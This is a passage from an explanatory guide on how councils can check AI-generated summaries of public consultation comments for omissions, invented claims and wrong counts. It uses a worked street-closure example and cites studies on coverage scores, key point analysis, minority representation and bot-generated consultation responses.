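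The second step comes before the third because someone who has just read "lost trade" is more likely to find it in an ambiguous comment. Having residents name their own main point when they comment is better still. Each resident counts once, even if they comment three times. A resident's other points, such as the shopkeeper's about the loading bay, can go in a second column.

For the street, the result looks like this:

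| Main point | Contributors | Claim that reports it |
|---|---|---|
| Close the street, for cleaner air or safer crossings | 120 | 1 and 2 |
| Close it only if deliveries continue | 30 | 3 |
| Keep it open, because shops would lose trade | 12 | 4 |
| Keep it open, because disabled people need access | 38 | None |

Three of the four main points appear in the summary, so coverage is

(120 + 30 + 12) / 200 = 162/200 = 81%

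The 38 missing people all made the same point, and they are 76% of the opponents. If each had made a different point, 81% might be about as good as a five-sentence summary can do. Because 81% sounds respectable in either case, the council should publish the list of unmatched points along with the percentage.

The counts also show that claim 4 is wrong, since 12 of 50 is 24%, which isn't "mainly". Claim 1 is accurate, because 75% of the contributors support the closure with or without a condition. Claim 5 doesn't appear in the table. The model may have invented it, or free buses could have been somebody's second or third point, so the council would need to check the original contributions.

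At a minute per comment, one person could trace all 200 comments in about three and a half hours. With 10,000 comments, a random sample of 300 would estimate the coverage to within about four or five percentage points, but it can easily include nobody from a small group.

### How the matching rule changes the result

The 81% depends on what counts as a match. Suppose that 10 of the 30 residents who set a condition insisted on deliveries all day, which claim 3 doesn't mention. Three reasonable-sounding rules then give three different results:

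| A claim matches a comment if it reports | Contributors matched | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| The same side | 200 | 100% |
| The same side and the same reason or condition | 162 | 81% |
| The same side, reason or condition, and its details | 152 | 76% |

Under the loosest rule, the 38 residents with access concerns match claim 4 because that claim is about opponents, so the omission goes undetected. Under the strictest rule, almost any summary fails, since a summary has to drop details. The middle rule is usually the most useful for a council, which can't address objections without knowing the reasons for them. A coverage figure means little unless the council also publishes the rule used to calculate it.

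### Key point analysis

IBM researchers developed an earlier method, key point analysis, for this kind of matching and counting. *Overview of the 2021 Key Point Analysis Shared Task* (2021) describes its output as a short list of the most prominent points in a collection of opinions, with a measure of how common each one is. Readers can open a point to see the texts matched to it. For example, in one list of arguments for banning homeschooling, 61 were matched to the point that mainstream schools are essential for social skills, and 20 to the point that parents aren't qualified as teachers.

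That list comes from Bar-Haim, Eden and colleagues (2020), in *From Arguments to Key Points*. They had a professional debater write up to seven key points for each side of 28 topics without seeing the arguments. Eight people then read each argument and chose the key points it matched. A match counted if at least 60% of these readers chose it. Of about 6,500 arguments, 72.5% matched a key point, 4.7% matched none, and 22.8% were ambiguous because the readers couldn't agree. Counting the ambiguous arguments as covered would raise coverage to about 95%, so the matching rule can change measured coverage in real data too.

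The researchers also dropped 135 of the 378 key points because fewer than three arguments matched them. This makes sense for a dataset meant to train software, but in a consultation the same cutoff would delete the rarest views.

In *Quantitative Argument Summarization and Beyond*, Bar-Haim, Kantor and colleagues (2020) used software to choose the key points as well. The software picks out short, well-written comments as candidates, matches all the other comments to them, keeps the candidates with the most matches and removes near-duplicates. One test used a survey in Austin, Texas, that asked residents for one thing they would tell the mayor. When the software matched only the 60% of comments with the highest-confidence matches, 76% of the matches were correct. When it had to match every comment to one of the 20 key points, only 51% were correct. In a separate test on product reviews, a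 loose setting put around 90% of the comments on most topics under a single point, so high coverage can be a sign of bad matching.

Austin's most common key point was "Consider a monorail system to help traffic congestion", matched to 9% of the comments. But the two comments that matched it best only complained about traffic. The software had labeled a whole group with one resident's comment, so a reader would think that 9% of people wanted a monorail. The researchers suggest changing the label to "Reduce traffic congestion" and matching the comments again. Anyone who counts views this way should read several comments from each group to check that the label fits, because the count can be roughly right even when the label is wrong.

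Matches made by people can also be unreliable. In *Key Point Analysis Needs Structure Recovery* (Shi and Cocarascu, 2026), new readers checked part of a standard dataset and judged that only 68% of the arguments matched to a key point shared its reasoning. On one topic, they also checked the arguments labelled as unmatched and found that only about a third had no matching point. Few people did the checking, so these percentages are rough, but they show both wrong matches and missed ones. A council should therefore check a sample of the matched comments as well as the unmatched ones.

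Van der Meer, Jonker and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Analysis of Diversity in Argument Summarization*, found that older methods, including both specialised software and ChatGPT, had particular trouble representing arguments that few people shared. They also mention a method that discards arguments matching no key point. The discarded arguments are the first ones to read in forward tracing.

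### Counting reasons with newer models

Newer models are good at identifying which side people are on, but much less consistent at identifying their reasons. In *When Models Disagree*, Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026) gave four models 1,260 public comments on a US rule about which foods shops must stock to accept food benefits. The models correctly identified support or opposition in 91% to 96% of a test sample. When they had to choose the main argument from 17 categories written by experts, they were right only 41% to 70% of the time, and all four agreed on just 30% of the comments. When they made up their own categories, all four agreed on 1.4% of the comments.

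In some of these disagreements, every model's label is fair. For example, a convenience store worker objected that stocking rules would make perishable food go to waste, and the models labelled this as a burden on small stores, as inventory waste or as an effect on small business. Even so, a sentence such as "opponents mainly fear waste" could be true with one model's categories and false with another's. The accuracy figures also rely on a single reading of 150 comments.

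Errors of this kind also distort the size of groups. Suppose a model gets the reason right for 70% of the 50 opponents of the street closure, and confuses access with trade for the rest. It would attribute the fear of lost trade to about 20 people:

12 × 0.7 + 38 × 0.3 = 19.8

The count would still show that "mainly" is wrong, but trade would look much more important than it is. A council can therefore rely on a model to count supporters and opponents, after a quick check, but a person should read the comments before the council publishes a count of reasons. With 50 opponents, this takes less than an hour. In a large consultation, the council could run two models and have people read the comments on which the models disagree, plus a sample of the rest.

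Counting can also help before the model writes the summary. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026) reviews an approach in which the model first works out how common each opinion is. With larger models, this can improve coverage of minority opinions, but it works less consistently with smaller ones. Some systems lose views earlier because, to save money, they give the model only part of the input. *Large Language Models for Token-Efficient and Semantic-Preserving Opinion Summarization* (2026) measures how well different ways of choosing that part preserve the topics in the full set. A council should ask its contractor whether the model received every comment.

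### Scores for coverage and erasure

Reading everything is slow, so several researchers have proposed automatic scores. Zaghouani's *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* proposes a coverage score. Software groups similar comments using embeddings, then finds the part of the summary closest in meaning to any comment in each group. A perfect match has a similarity of 1. The coverage score is the average of these similarities across groups, and the organiser can weight the groups equally or by size.

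Suppose the access group has a similarity of 0.5 and the other three groups in the street example have 0.9. Weighted by size, the coverage score is

0.9 × 162/200 + 0.5 × 38/200 ≈ 0.82

With equal weights, the average is 0.80. Neither average is low enough to raise concern, so the separate group scores are more useful. Zaghouani suggests flagging any group below 0.7, which would catch the access group here, but adds that organisers need to adjust this limit to match human judgements.

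The erasure score measures how much a summary leaves out important criticisms. For each comment that somebody has flagged as an important criticism, the software multiplies the comment's importance by one minus its similarity to the closest part of the summary, and adds up the results. If all 38 access comments are flagged, each with an importance of 1 and a similarity of 0.5, the score is 19. It would be zero if nobody had flagged them, so the score can't reveal an omission that everyone has overlooked.

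Both scores rely on embeddings, which can be similar for opposite opinions, or for a specific demand and a vague phrase on the same subject. The coverage score has a further weakness because it uses only the comment closest to the summary. If one of the 38 residents added that shops would lose their disabled customers, her comment would be close to claim 4, and the whole group could count as covered. Zaghouani hasn't tested how often this would happen.

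Karkehabadi and colleagues change one fact in the source text, such as "nearly three quarters of primary schools" to "nearly two thirds", and measure how much this lowers the probability a language model assigns to the existing summary. The probability should drop if the summary reports the fact and change little if the summary omits it.

They tested this method on 80 pairs of meeting summaries, where one summary in each pair included a fact that the other omitted. Given one summary of each kind, guessing would identify the one with the omission half the time. Their method did so 76% to 83% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 64% for the best method that only compared texts. But after they corrected for the effect of harmless rewording, a simpler version's score fell to about 60%. Someone also has to choose which fact to test, so the method can confirm a suspected omission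 but can't suggest which facts to check.

Before relying on any score, a council should test it on a summary with a known fault, because some scores may miss the fault. For example, it could delete claim 3 from the street summary and check whether the score drops for the 30 residents behind that claim. *Explanation Systems for Approval-Based Multiwinner Voting* (2026) applied three fairness measures from voting theory to a ten-statement summary that seemed unbalanced. Two reflected the imbalance, but the third gave nearly everyone a similar score.

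### What DeliberationBank found about minority views

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* is the largest study of how AI summaries treat minority views. Its dataset is called DeliberationBank. The study used 4,500 raters, none of whom had contributed any of the 3,000 opinions being summarised. They judged how well a summary represented their own view, how informative and how neutral it was, and whether they would approve of policymakers using it.

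The researchers then asked general-purpose AI models to give the same ratings. Their correlation with the human ratings never exceeded 0.4, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. A council that asks a chatbot whether a summary represents everyone will get a poor prediction of what people would say. The small model that the researchers trained on the human ratings reached only about 0.48. When they used it to rank five summarisers, its ranking matched the human one perfectly on informativeness but only moderately on representation.

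This trained judge, not people, scored all 18 models' summaries and produced the results on minorities. The researchers collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two of the questions and asked the writers whether they thought their opinion differed from that of most people in the US. On a scale from 0 to 1, the summaries scored lower at representing people who said yes than at representing everyone else, by up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on how AI had changed people's lives. For randomly picked groups, the difference was only 0.001 to 0.002.

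The gap of 0.08 is about as large as the difference in overall score between the best and worst of the 18 models, which was about 0.07. On tariffs, feeling in the minority could therefore matter about as much as the choice of model. The random groups show that the gap isn't just chance, but they don't rule out a bias in the judge. The judge may give lower scores to hesitant or unusual writing even when the summary covers it, and only ratings from the people themselves could settle whether it does.

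The researchers also used embeddings to look for minorities, by finding opinions unlike others on the same side or topic. On tariffs, they selected the most unusual 10% on each side. Across all ten questions, the unusual opinions also scored lower, by about 0.04 on average.

### People who don't know their view is rare

Most people who felt they were in the minority did not have statistically rare opinions. On each question, of the people who felt in the minority or had a rare opinion, fewer than 10% fit both descriptions. One person who was unsure about tariffs and wanted more data felt unusual, although many others had written much the same. Another argued that tariffs help restart conversations about race, which hardly anyone else said, but didn't feel in the minority.

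The low overlap could occur even if having a rare opinion and feeling in the minority were unrelated. If 108 of 1,000 people had rare opinions and 200 felt in the minority, we would expect about 22 people to be in both groups by chance, which is 8% of the 286 in either. Most likely, feeling in the minority is a weak predictor of having a rare opinion. Embeddings are also an imperfect measure of rarity, since an ordinary opinion in odd wording can look unusual.

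This matters for any council that relies on contributors to report when their views are left out. A resident can notice that her view is missing without knowing how common it is, but if she assumes that everybody thinks as she does, she may take a general sentence about "practical concerns" to include her and look no further. Someone who feels ignored may report an omission even though a claim covers her point. The study didn't test either possibility, but both seem likely enough that the council shouldn't treat a lack of complaints as evidence of full coverage. Inviting "people with minority views" to check the summary would also miss many of those whose views are rare. Forward tracing doesn't depend on how people see themselves, because someone looks for every contributor's point in the summary.

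### Deciding in advance what to leave out

A summary has to leave things out, but that doesn't justify what the street summary omits. One of its five claims is about free buses and another is about a worry that 12 people had, yet it leaves out a worry that 38 people had.

A short text can also cover more viewpoints than a longer one. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) compared AI statements of at most 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words, with Swiss parties' press releases on 12 projects put to a popular vote. The AI statements generally covered more of the viewpoints within a party. However, those viewpoints came from AI agents playing lawmakers, and a party may not want its press release to show internal disagreements.

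The fairest way to decide what to leave out is to set an inclusion rule before reading the comments. The simplest rule is a threshold, such as giving a claim in the summary to every main point shared by at least 5% of contributors. All four groups in the street example would qualify, since the smallest has 12 of the 200 people. At 10%, trade would drop out and access would stay in. Either threshold would have produced a better summary than the model's. But 5% of 10,000 people is 500, so a large consultation needs a lower percentage or a fixed number, such as 50.

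Justified representation, a rule from voting theory, adjusts to the length of the summary. If 200 people contribute and the summary has room for five points, any 40 people who share a view are entitled to have at least one of them represented. The 38 residents with access concerns would fall just short. With six points, the threshold would drop to 34 people and they would qualify.

The rule is weaker than it sounds, because one popular statement can satisfy it for many groups at once. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) gives an example in which seven opinions are chosen. Two very popular ones might meet the requirement, and the rule would then place no limits on the other five. In the street example, "The council should listen to residents" could satisfy the rule for everyone without mentioning access. A council that uses this rule should count people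 as represented only if the summary reports their main point.

Numbers shouldn't decide everything. If a single resident points out that fire engines couldn't turn round in the closed street, the council needs to know, however few people noticed. The same goes for points that bear on a legal duty, such as access for disabled people. A published rule for the street consultation could read:

- Each contributor counts once, and the council reports identical campaign letters separately.
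- Every main point shared by at least 5% of contributors gets its own claim, with the number of people beside it.
- Points about safety or legal duties go in regardless of numbers.
- "Most" means more than half of the contributors or of the group named in the sentence.
- All other points appear in an annex, with their counts.

The council should publish this rule and the matching rule when it invites comments. Otherwise, it could choose the threshold after seeing whom it would exclude. But publishing the threshold early also tells campaigners how many letters they need to get a point into the summary, which is one reason to report identical letters separately. The annex makes the exact threshold matter less for small groups. If the council had chosen 10%, the summary would have omitted the claim made by the 12 residents worried about trade, but a councillor could still have found their objection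 in the annex and seen how many people raised it.

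## How to combine the two checks and correct the summary

An inclusion rule determines what belongs in a summary, but someone still has to find the faults in what the model wrote. No single check finds all six kinds of fault. The table below applies when contributors rate the whole summary in the endorsement check and whoever traces the quotes reads the full comments, not just the quotes.

| Fault | Endorsement check | Backward tracing | Forward tracing |
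|---|---|---|---|
| Invented claim | Sometimes: people know they didn't say it but assume somebody else did | Usually: the search finds no supporting statement | Sometimes: the claim is left over with no comment matched to it |
| Changed meaning | Sometimes: authors know what they meant, but many miss the change or prefer the new wording | Usually: the full comment contradicts the claim | Sometimes: a loose matching rule accepts the claim anyway |
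| Omitted view | Sometimes: the people affected can report it, if they reply | Misses: there is no claim to start from | Usually: their comments match no claim |
| Wrong count or weight | Misses: contributors know only their own comment | Misses: genuine quotes can accompany a wrong number | Usually: it includes a count |
| False agreement | Sometimes: dissenters object, unless the wording is vague enough to suit them too | Sometimes: it works if the search also looks for contradicting statements | Usually: the dissenters' comments match no claim |
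| Slanted tone | Sometimes: people may reject unflattering words but accept flattering ones | Misses: the facts can still match the quotes | Misses: the claim still reports the point |

These ratings are judgements, because nobody seems to have tried all three checks on the same summaries with planted faults. A council that skips forward tracing shouldn't use words like "most" or "mainly" in its published summary. None of the three checks is reliable for judging tone, so that needs blind readers.

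### Trace and repair first, then ask

The council should trace the summary back to the comments and correct it before showing it to contributors. Most residents will read a summary carefully once at best. That effort should go to checking things only they know, such as what they meant, rather than to finding the error about free buses, which a search of the comments would have found in minutes.

Tracing also provides the information needed for a good endorsement check. It groups residents by viewpoint, so the council can compare answers across viewpoints, and it matches each comment with a claim, so residents can see the two side by side.

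Another reason is that an endorsement rate applies only to the version people read. If the council asks for endorsement first and then rewrites two claims, it has no rate for the text it publishes. After getting a rate of 82%, it may also be reluctant to spend another day looking for faults.

Tracing can introduce errors. Someone who takes a sarcastic comment literally may change a correct claim to a wrong one, and only the person who wrote the comment can point out the mistake. The council should therefore trace any claim again after changing it. Editing the faulty claims by hand is also safer than having the model write a new summary, which could contain new errors anywhere.

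If the council corrects the summary before residents see it, residents won't learn how many mistakes the model made. The council should therefore publish all its corrections, including these early ones.

Zaghouani's *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* recommends asking participants in stages. A random group reviews the text, the organiser revises it, and then everyone votes on it, with a minimum turnout. For the street, 40 residents could review the summary first, and the other 160 would see a better version. However, a random 40 would include only two or three of the 12 people worried about trade, so the council should choose the first group by viewpoint.

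### How to read the two results together

Neither check has an official pass mark. An endorsement rate is high if it is well above the rate for a decoy, and links are sound if an audit finds few failures and every claim has some support.

If endorsement is high and the links are sound, the summary is probably accurate in what it says. It could still leave out a small group, or be so vague that nobody can object to it. Coverage and the endorsement rate for each viewpoint help rule out these problems.

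When endorsement is high but the links are unsound, people approve of claims that nobody can find in the comments. They may be agreeing out of habit, or the model may have written something plausible that they like. The claims may also be true and the search may have missed the right comments, so the council should search again before deleting anything. In a group statement, the council could keep a new idea that residents endorse, as long as it says that the idea came from the model.

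When the quote links are sound but endorsement is low, each claim reflects a view somebody expressed, but many participants don't find their own view in the summary. The most likely cause is that the summary left something out, though some people may answer "no" because they dislike what the majority wants. Their written corrections should show which explanation is right. The council shouldn't make the wording more agreeable to raise the endorsement rate, because that can hide a real disagreement.

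If both results are bad, starting again from the comments is usually quicker than repairing the text. The council should first check what the model received, since a badly scanned file or a missing batch of comments would spoil the next summary too.

### The street summary, corrected

The street council asked its residents first. Of the 100 who saw the real summary, 82 endorsed it:

| Viewpoint | Saw the summary | Endorsed it | Rate |
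|---|---|---|---|
| Support the closure, outright or if deliveries continue | 75 | 70 | 93% |
| Oppose it because of lost trade | 6 | 6 | 100% |
| Oppose it because of access for disabled people | 19 | 6 | 32% |
| Everyone | 100 | 82 | 82% |

People with access concerns were 19 of the 100 residents but 13 of the 18 who rejected the summary. The other six endorsed it, but they may not have found their view in it. The decoy result is consistent with 38% of residents endorsing any summary, and at that rate about seven of the 19 would endorse this one whatever it said.

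All six residents worried about trade endorsed the summary, although claim 4 exaggerates how common their worry is. Seventy supporters also endorsed it, although claim 5, which says residents demand free buses, has no source. The endorsement check pointed to the omission, but only tracing could show these two errors.

With both sets of results, the council can correct the text:

| Original claim | Corrected claim | Reason |
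|---|---|---|
| 1. Most residents support the closure | 1. Of the 200 residents who commented, 150 support the closure | The council knows nothing about residents who didn't comment |
| 2. Supporters want cleaner air and safer crossings | 2. No change | The comments support both halves |
| 3. Some would support it only if deliveries continue | 3. Thirty of the 150 would support it only if deliveries continue | "Some" gave no number |
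| 4. Opponents mainly fear lost trade | 4. Twelve of the 50 opponents fear that shops would lose trade | Twelve of 50 isn't "mainly" |
| 5. Residents want free buses in return | 5. The other 38 opponents object because disabled people need access to the street | Nobody asked for free buses, and the summary left out the most common objection |

The late-bus complaint and the shopkeeper's comment about the loading bay go in the annex. The corrected summary includes access and still has five claims, so the original didn't leave access out for lack of space.

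A second round should mainly test the changes. Every resident has already seen either the faulty summary or the decoy, so a higher overall endorsement rate could partly reflect relief that the council listened. The council should show all 38 people with access concerns their own comment beside the new claim 5 and ask what the claim leaves out or changes. It should also ask the 12 people worried about trade whether claim 4 still gives their reason, and ask 30 randomly chosen supporters whether the edits removed anything that mattered to them.

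The council should decide beforehand what would lead to another revision, so that it doesn't keep asking until it gets an endorsement rate it likes. For example, it could revise claim 5 again if at least three of the 38 name the same fault, and otherwise publish the remaining objections in the annex.

### How contributors can challenge a claim

Some residents will find a fault after the second round, so they need a way to challenge a claim. Zaghouani proposes a procedure for this but hasn't yet tested it. Participants can flag any clause that misrepresents what they contributed, and attach their original words and an explanation of up to 100 words. Each person gets three challenges per round, or up to five if their group is poorly represented. The model then suggests two or three other wordings.

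The target for reviewing a challenge is four hours, and unresolved disputes go to a human facilitator. Facilitators can veto any text if they record their reasons. Participants can force a reconsideration only if enough of them want it, for example 20% of those still active.

In the paper's imagined example, 200 people discuss urban transport and 12 of them want better access for disabled people. The draft mentions "inclusive design" but not wheelchair-accessible vehicles. One of the 12 objects and picks a better wording from three suggestions, and the system puts it in the text without needing a facilitator.

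This procedure would have worked less well for the street. The residents who raised access concerns had no clause to flag, so the form would need an option to report missing points. If all 200 residents were still active, 20% would be 40 people, two more than the 38 with access concerns. It also seems unwise to let one person choose the wording for a whole group without anyone checking what the others wrote.

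A resident should have the final say on what her own comment meant, but not on what the summary says about other people. If a supporter disputes the claim about access because he doesn't know anyone who is worried about it, the council should keep the claim, since 38 comments raise the point. If the wheelchair user objects that "access" is too vague because her problem is getting from a car to her front door, the reviewer should accept her account and then read the other 37 comments before changing the claim.

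The reviewer should be someone who neither supports nor opposes the closure. An officer from another department may be enough for most disputes, with an outsider for the most serious ones. Four hours is enough time for people at a one-day event to read the summary and respond, but people who commented online need a week or two.

For each challenge, the council should record the original claim, the resident's comment it was based on, the objection, the decision, who made it and why, and any new wording. It should publish this log, including the challenges it refused, without residents' names. It should also compare how many challenges each group made and won, because people with more time and digital skill may dominate the process. Zaghouani warns that a challenge feature can be mostly for show, and suggests asking participants afterwards whether their objections received a proper response.

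### Corrections in the room

At a live event, the council should reverse the order and ask people first, while they are still there and remember what they said. People Powered's *Voice Matters* describes how this worked with Dembrane at a three-day panel in Derry/Londonderry in 2025, where 30 people discussed subjects including community safety and paramilitary violence. After each day, facilitators and Dembrane's staff presented the emerging findings and handed out printed summaries. Participants and facilitators could then correct mistakes before the organisers finalised that day's summary.

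The case study relies mostly on the organiser and Dembrane's co-founder, and doesn't give the number of corrections. It is therefore better evidence that the procedure is practical than that it finds most errors. Participants may also be reluctant to object in front of a group, so adding a private form would be useful.

Dembrane's design also limits later checks. The software deliberately doesn't record who said what. The organiser believes this made people feel safer, but it prevents anyone from counting how many people held a view or showing participants their own words. Dembrane deletes the data 30 days after the process, so any audit has to happen before then.

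Bridge's *An AI assistant for group discussions* (2026) gives a more independent account of a test in Ukraine, although Dembrane gave the organisers a discount. The organisers found that their prompts had led the tool to favour majority opinions and that minority voices "got lost". They concluded that minority views need a separate instruction. Having participants correct the summary in the room might not solve this, because a few people would have to notice the omission and speak up.

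In *Deliberative Muscles & AI*, Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues (2026) recommend that a facilitator review a first draft and the group then revise it together. One of the four authors runs Dembrane, which sells a tool for this, but the advice doesn't depend on any product. The main requirement is that participants see the draft, and People Powered's *Using AI after a participatory process finishes* reports that many AI features for making sense of the results are visible only to administrators.

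### False and coordinated contributors

Both checks assume that the comments came from real people who meant what they wrote. When the UK government consulted the public on smoking and youth vaping in late 2023, it received 118,756 responses and identified 90,835 of them, about 76%, as the work of bots (*Creating a smokefree generation and tackling youth vaping consultation*, 2024). Officials removed these and analysed the other 27,921.

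Nason Maani of the University of Edinburgh and Anna Gilmore of the University of Bath wrote a study of the case for the journal *Tobacco Control*. Removing the bots reversed the apparent balance of opinion on disposable vapes, according to the University of Bath's *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026). With the bots included, 81.3% of respondents would have seemed to oppose restrictions, but 79.6% of the valid respondents supported them, according to Bot Mutiny's news report on the study, *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026).

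Maani and Gilmore couldn't verify the government's sorting because the government refused to release the technical data. They don't know who sent the responses, and they don't say what technology the senders used, though press reports such as Bowthorpe's *Most responses to smoking bill consultation ‘generated by AI bots’* (2026) blamed AI.

The bots were fairly easy to spot because their answers didn't follow the route a person would take through the form, and many were duplicates sent in quick succession from a few internet addresses. They ticked boxes without writing any text, so they would have distorted the counts but not an AI summary of the comments.

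A language model could now write a different comment for every fake resident. If someone added 300 invented comments about lost trade to the 200 real ones about the street, the summary would report that 350 of 500 residents oppose the closure, and that 312 of those fear for the shops. Backward tracing would find a quote for every claim, and forward tracing would confirm the counts. If the council emailed its endorsement question, whoever invented the residents could answer yes for them.

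The council therefore has to look for fakes before it summarises anything. Zaghouani suggests flagging sudden bursts of submissions and batches with suspiciously similar wording, and telling participants about the filter so that they can appeal. An endorsement check by telephone can also help. In a random sample of 40 of the vaping responses, about 31 would have come from bots, so the council would soon have noticed that most of its calls went unanswered.

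This requires contact details, which can discourage people from taking part. But without identifying information, the council may be unable to find fakes. The department behind an Irish vaping consultation said it couldn't identify any response as fraudulent for this reason, and it took people's word that they lived in Ireland, according to The Irish Times' *Vaping firm used financial incentives for consultation submissions, government told* (2024). Bot detection doesn't catch submissions that a firm pays real people to send.

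Organised campaigns are harder to judge, because people who copy a letter may agree with every word. Davey (2023) reported in *Quarter of submissions from vape users to Australian inquiry parrot text* that 26% of individual responses to a vaping consultation contained text from an industry campaign's template. In an earlier UK consultation on plain tobacco packaging, all but 2,444 of the 668,433 responses came from campaigns. The inclusion rule requires counting campaign letters separately, which will get harder as campaigns use AI to reword each letter.

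### Leading questions and missing people

A summary can report answers accurately even if the question pushed people towards them. According to the UK government's *Creating a smokefree generation and tackling youth vaping* (2023), the vaping consultation asked whether shop notices "will need to be changed" when the new age limit for tobacco "comes into effect". Of those who answered, 71.8% agreed, but only 63.2% supported the age limit itself. Some people commented that they opposed the law, but that the notices would have to change if the law did.

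Another question was which flavours the government should allow in vapes, with three options. People who opposed any limit could only skip it or object in the text box. A summary with the claim that most respondents preferred one option could pass both checks, because the people who chose it would recognise their answer. The council should therefore print the original question beside each result, and have someone who opposes the plan read the questions before the consultation opens.

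Neither check includes people who never took part. Consultation Guru points out that analysing an unrepresentative group more accurately doesn't make it representative. The vaping consultation was partly about children, but only 248 of its 27,025 individual respondents (about 1%) were aged 13 to 17, compared with 5.8% of the population. Nearly half were between 35 and 54, an age group that makes up about a quarter of the population.

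Giving more weight to the few answers from teenagers would correct the proportions, but teenagers who respond to government consultations may not be typical. It is better to look for missing groups while the consultation is still open. In the street consultation, the council could visit a day centre for disabled people and talk to delivery drivers, who use the street but don't live there.

### What to publish about the checks

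The government's report on the vaping consultation is a good model for describing who answered. It gives the number of fraudulent responses, explains how officials found them, and compares respondents' ages and regions with those of the population. It is less informative about the comments. Software grouped them, and at least two officials named the themes for each question. The report lists the "main themes" on the tobacco age limit without saying how many people raised each one, and its methodology section doesn't give an error rate.

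A published group summary should report at least seven things about its checks. For the street, with an invented audit result, they might look like this:

| Item | Street closure |
|---|---|
| Question asked | "Does the summary report your view correctly?", with the options "yes", "no" and "my view isn't in the summary" |
| Who answered | All 200 residents who commented. Half saw the summary and half saw a decoy. The council found no fraudulent comments |
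| Results by viewpoint | First version: 70 of 75 supporters, 6 of 6 opponents worried about trade and 6 of 19 worried about access endorsed it. Second-round results appear separately |
| Decoy result | 50 of 100 endorsed a deliberately wrong summary |
| Link failure rate | 3 of 60 randomly chosen links failed, so the true rate is probably between 1% and 14% |
| Coverage | 81% before the corrections and 100% after, counting a match if a claim reports the same side and the same reason or condition |
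| Changes made | The council corrected two counts, limited claim 1 to people who commented, removed free buses and added access. The log lists every challenge |

The council should put this on the same page as the summary, because few readers will open a separate document. If it skipped a check, it should keep that check's row and write "not done".
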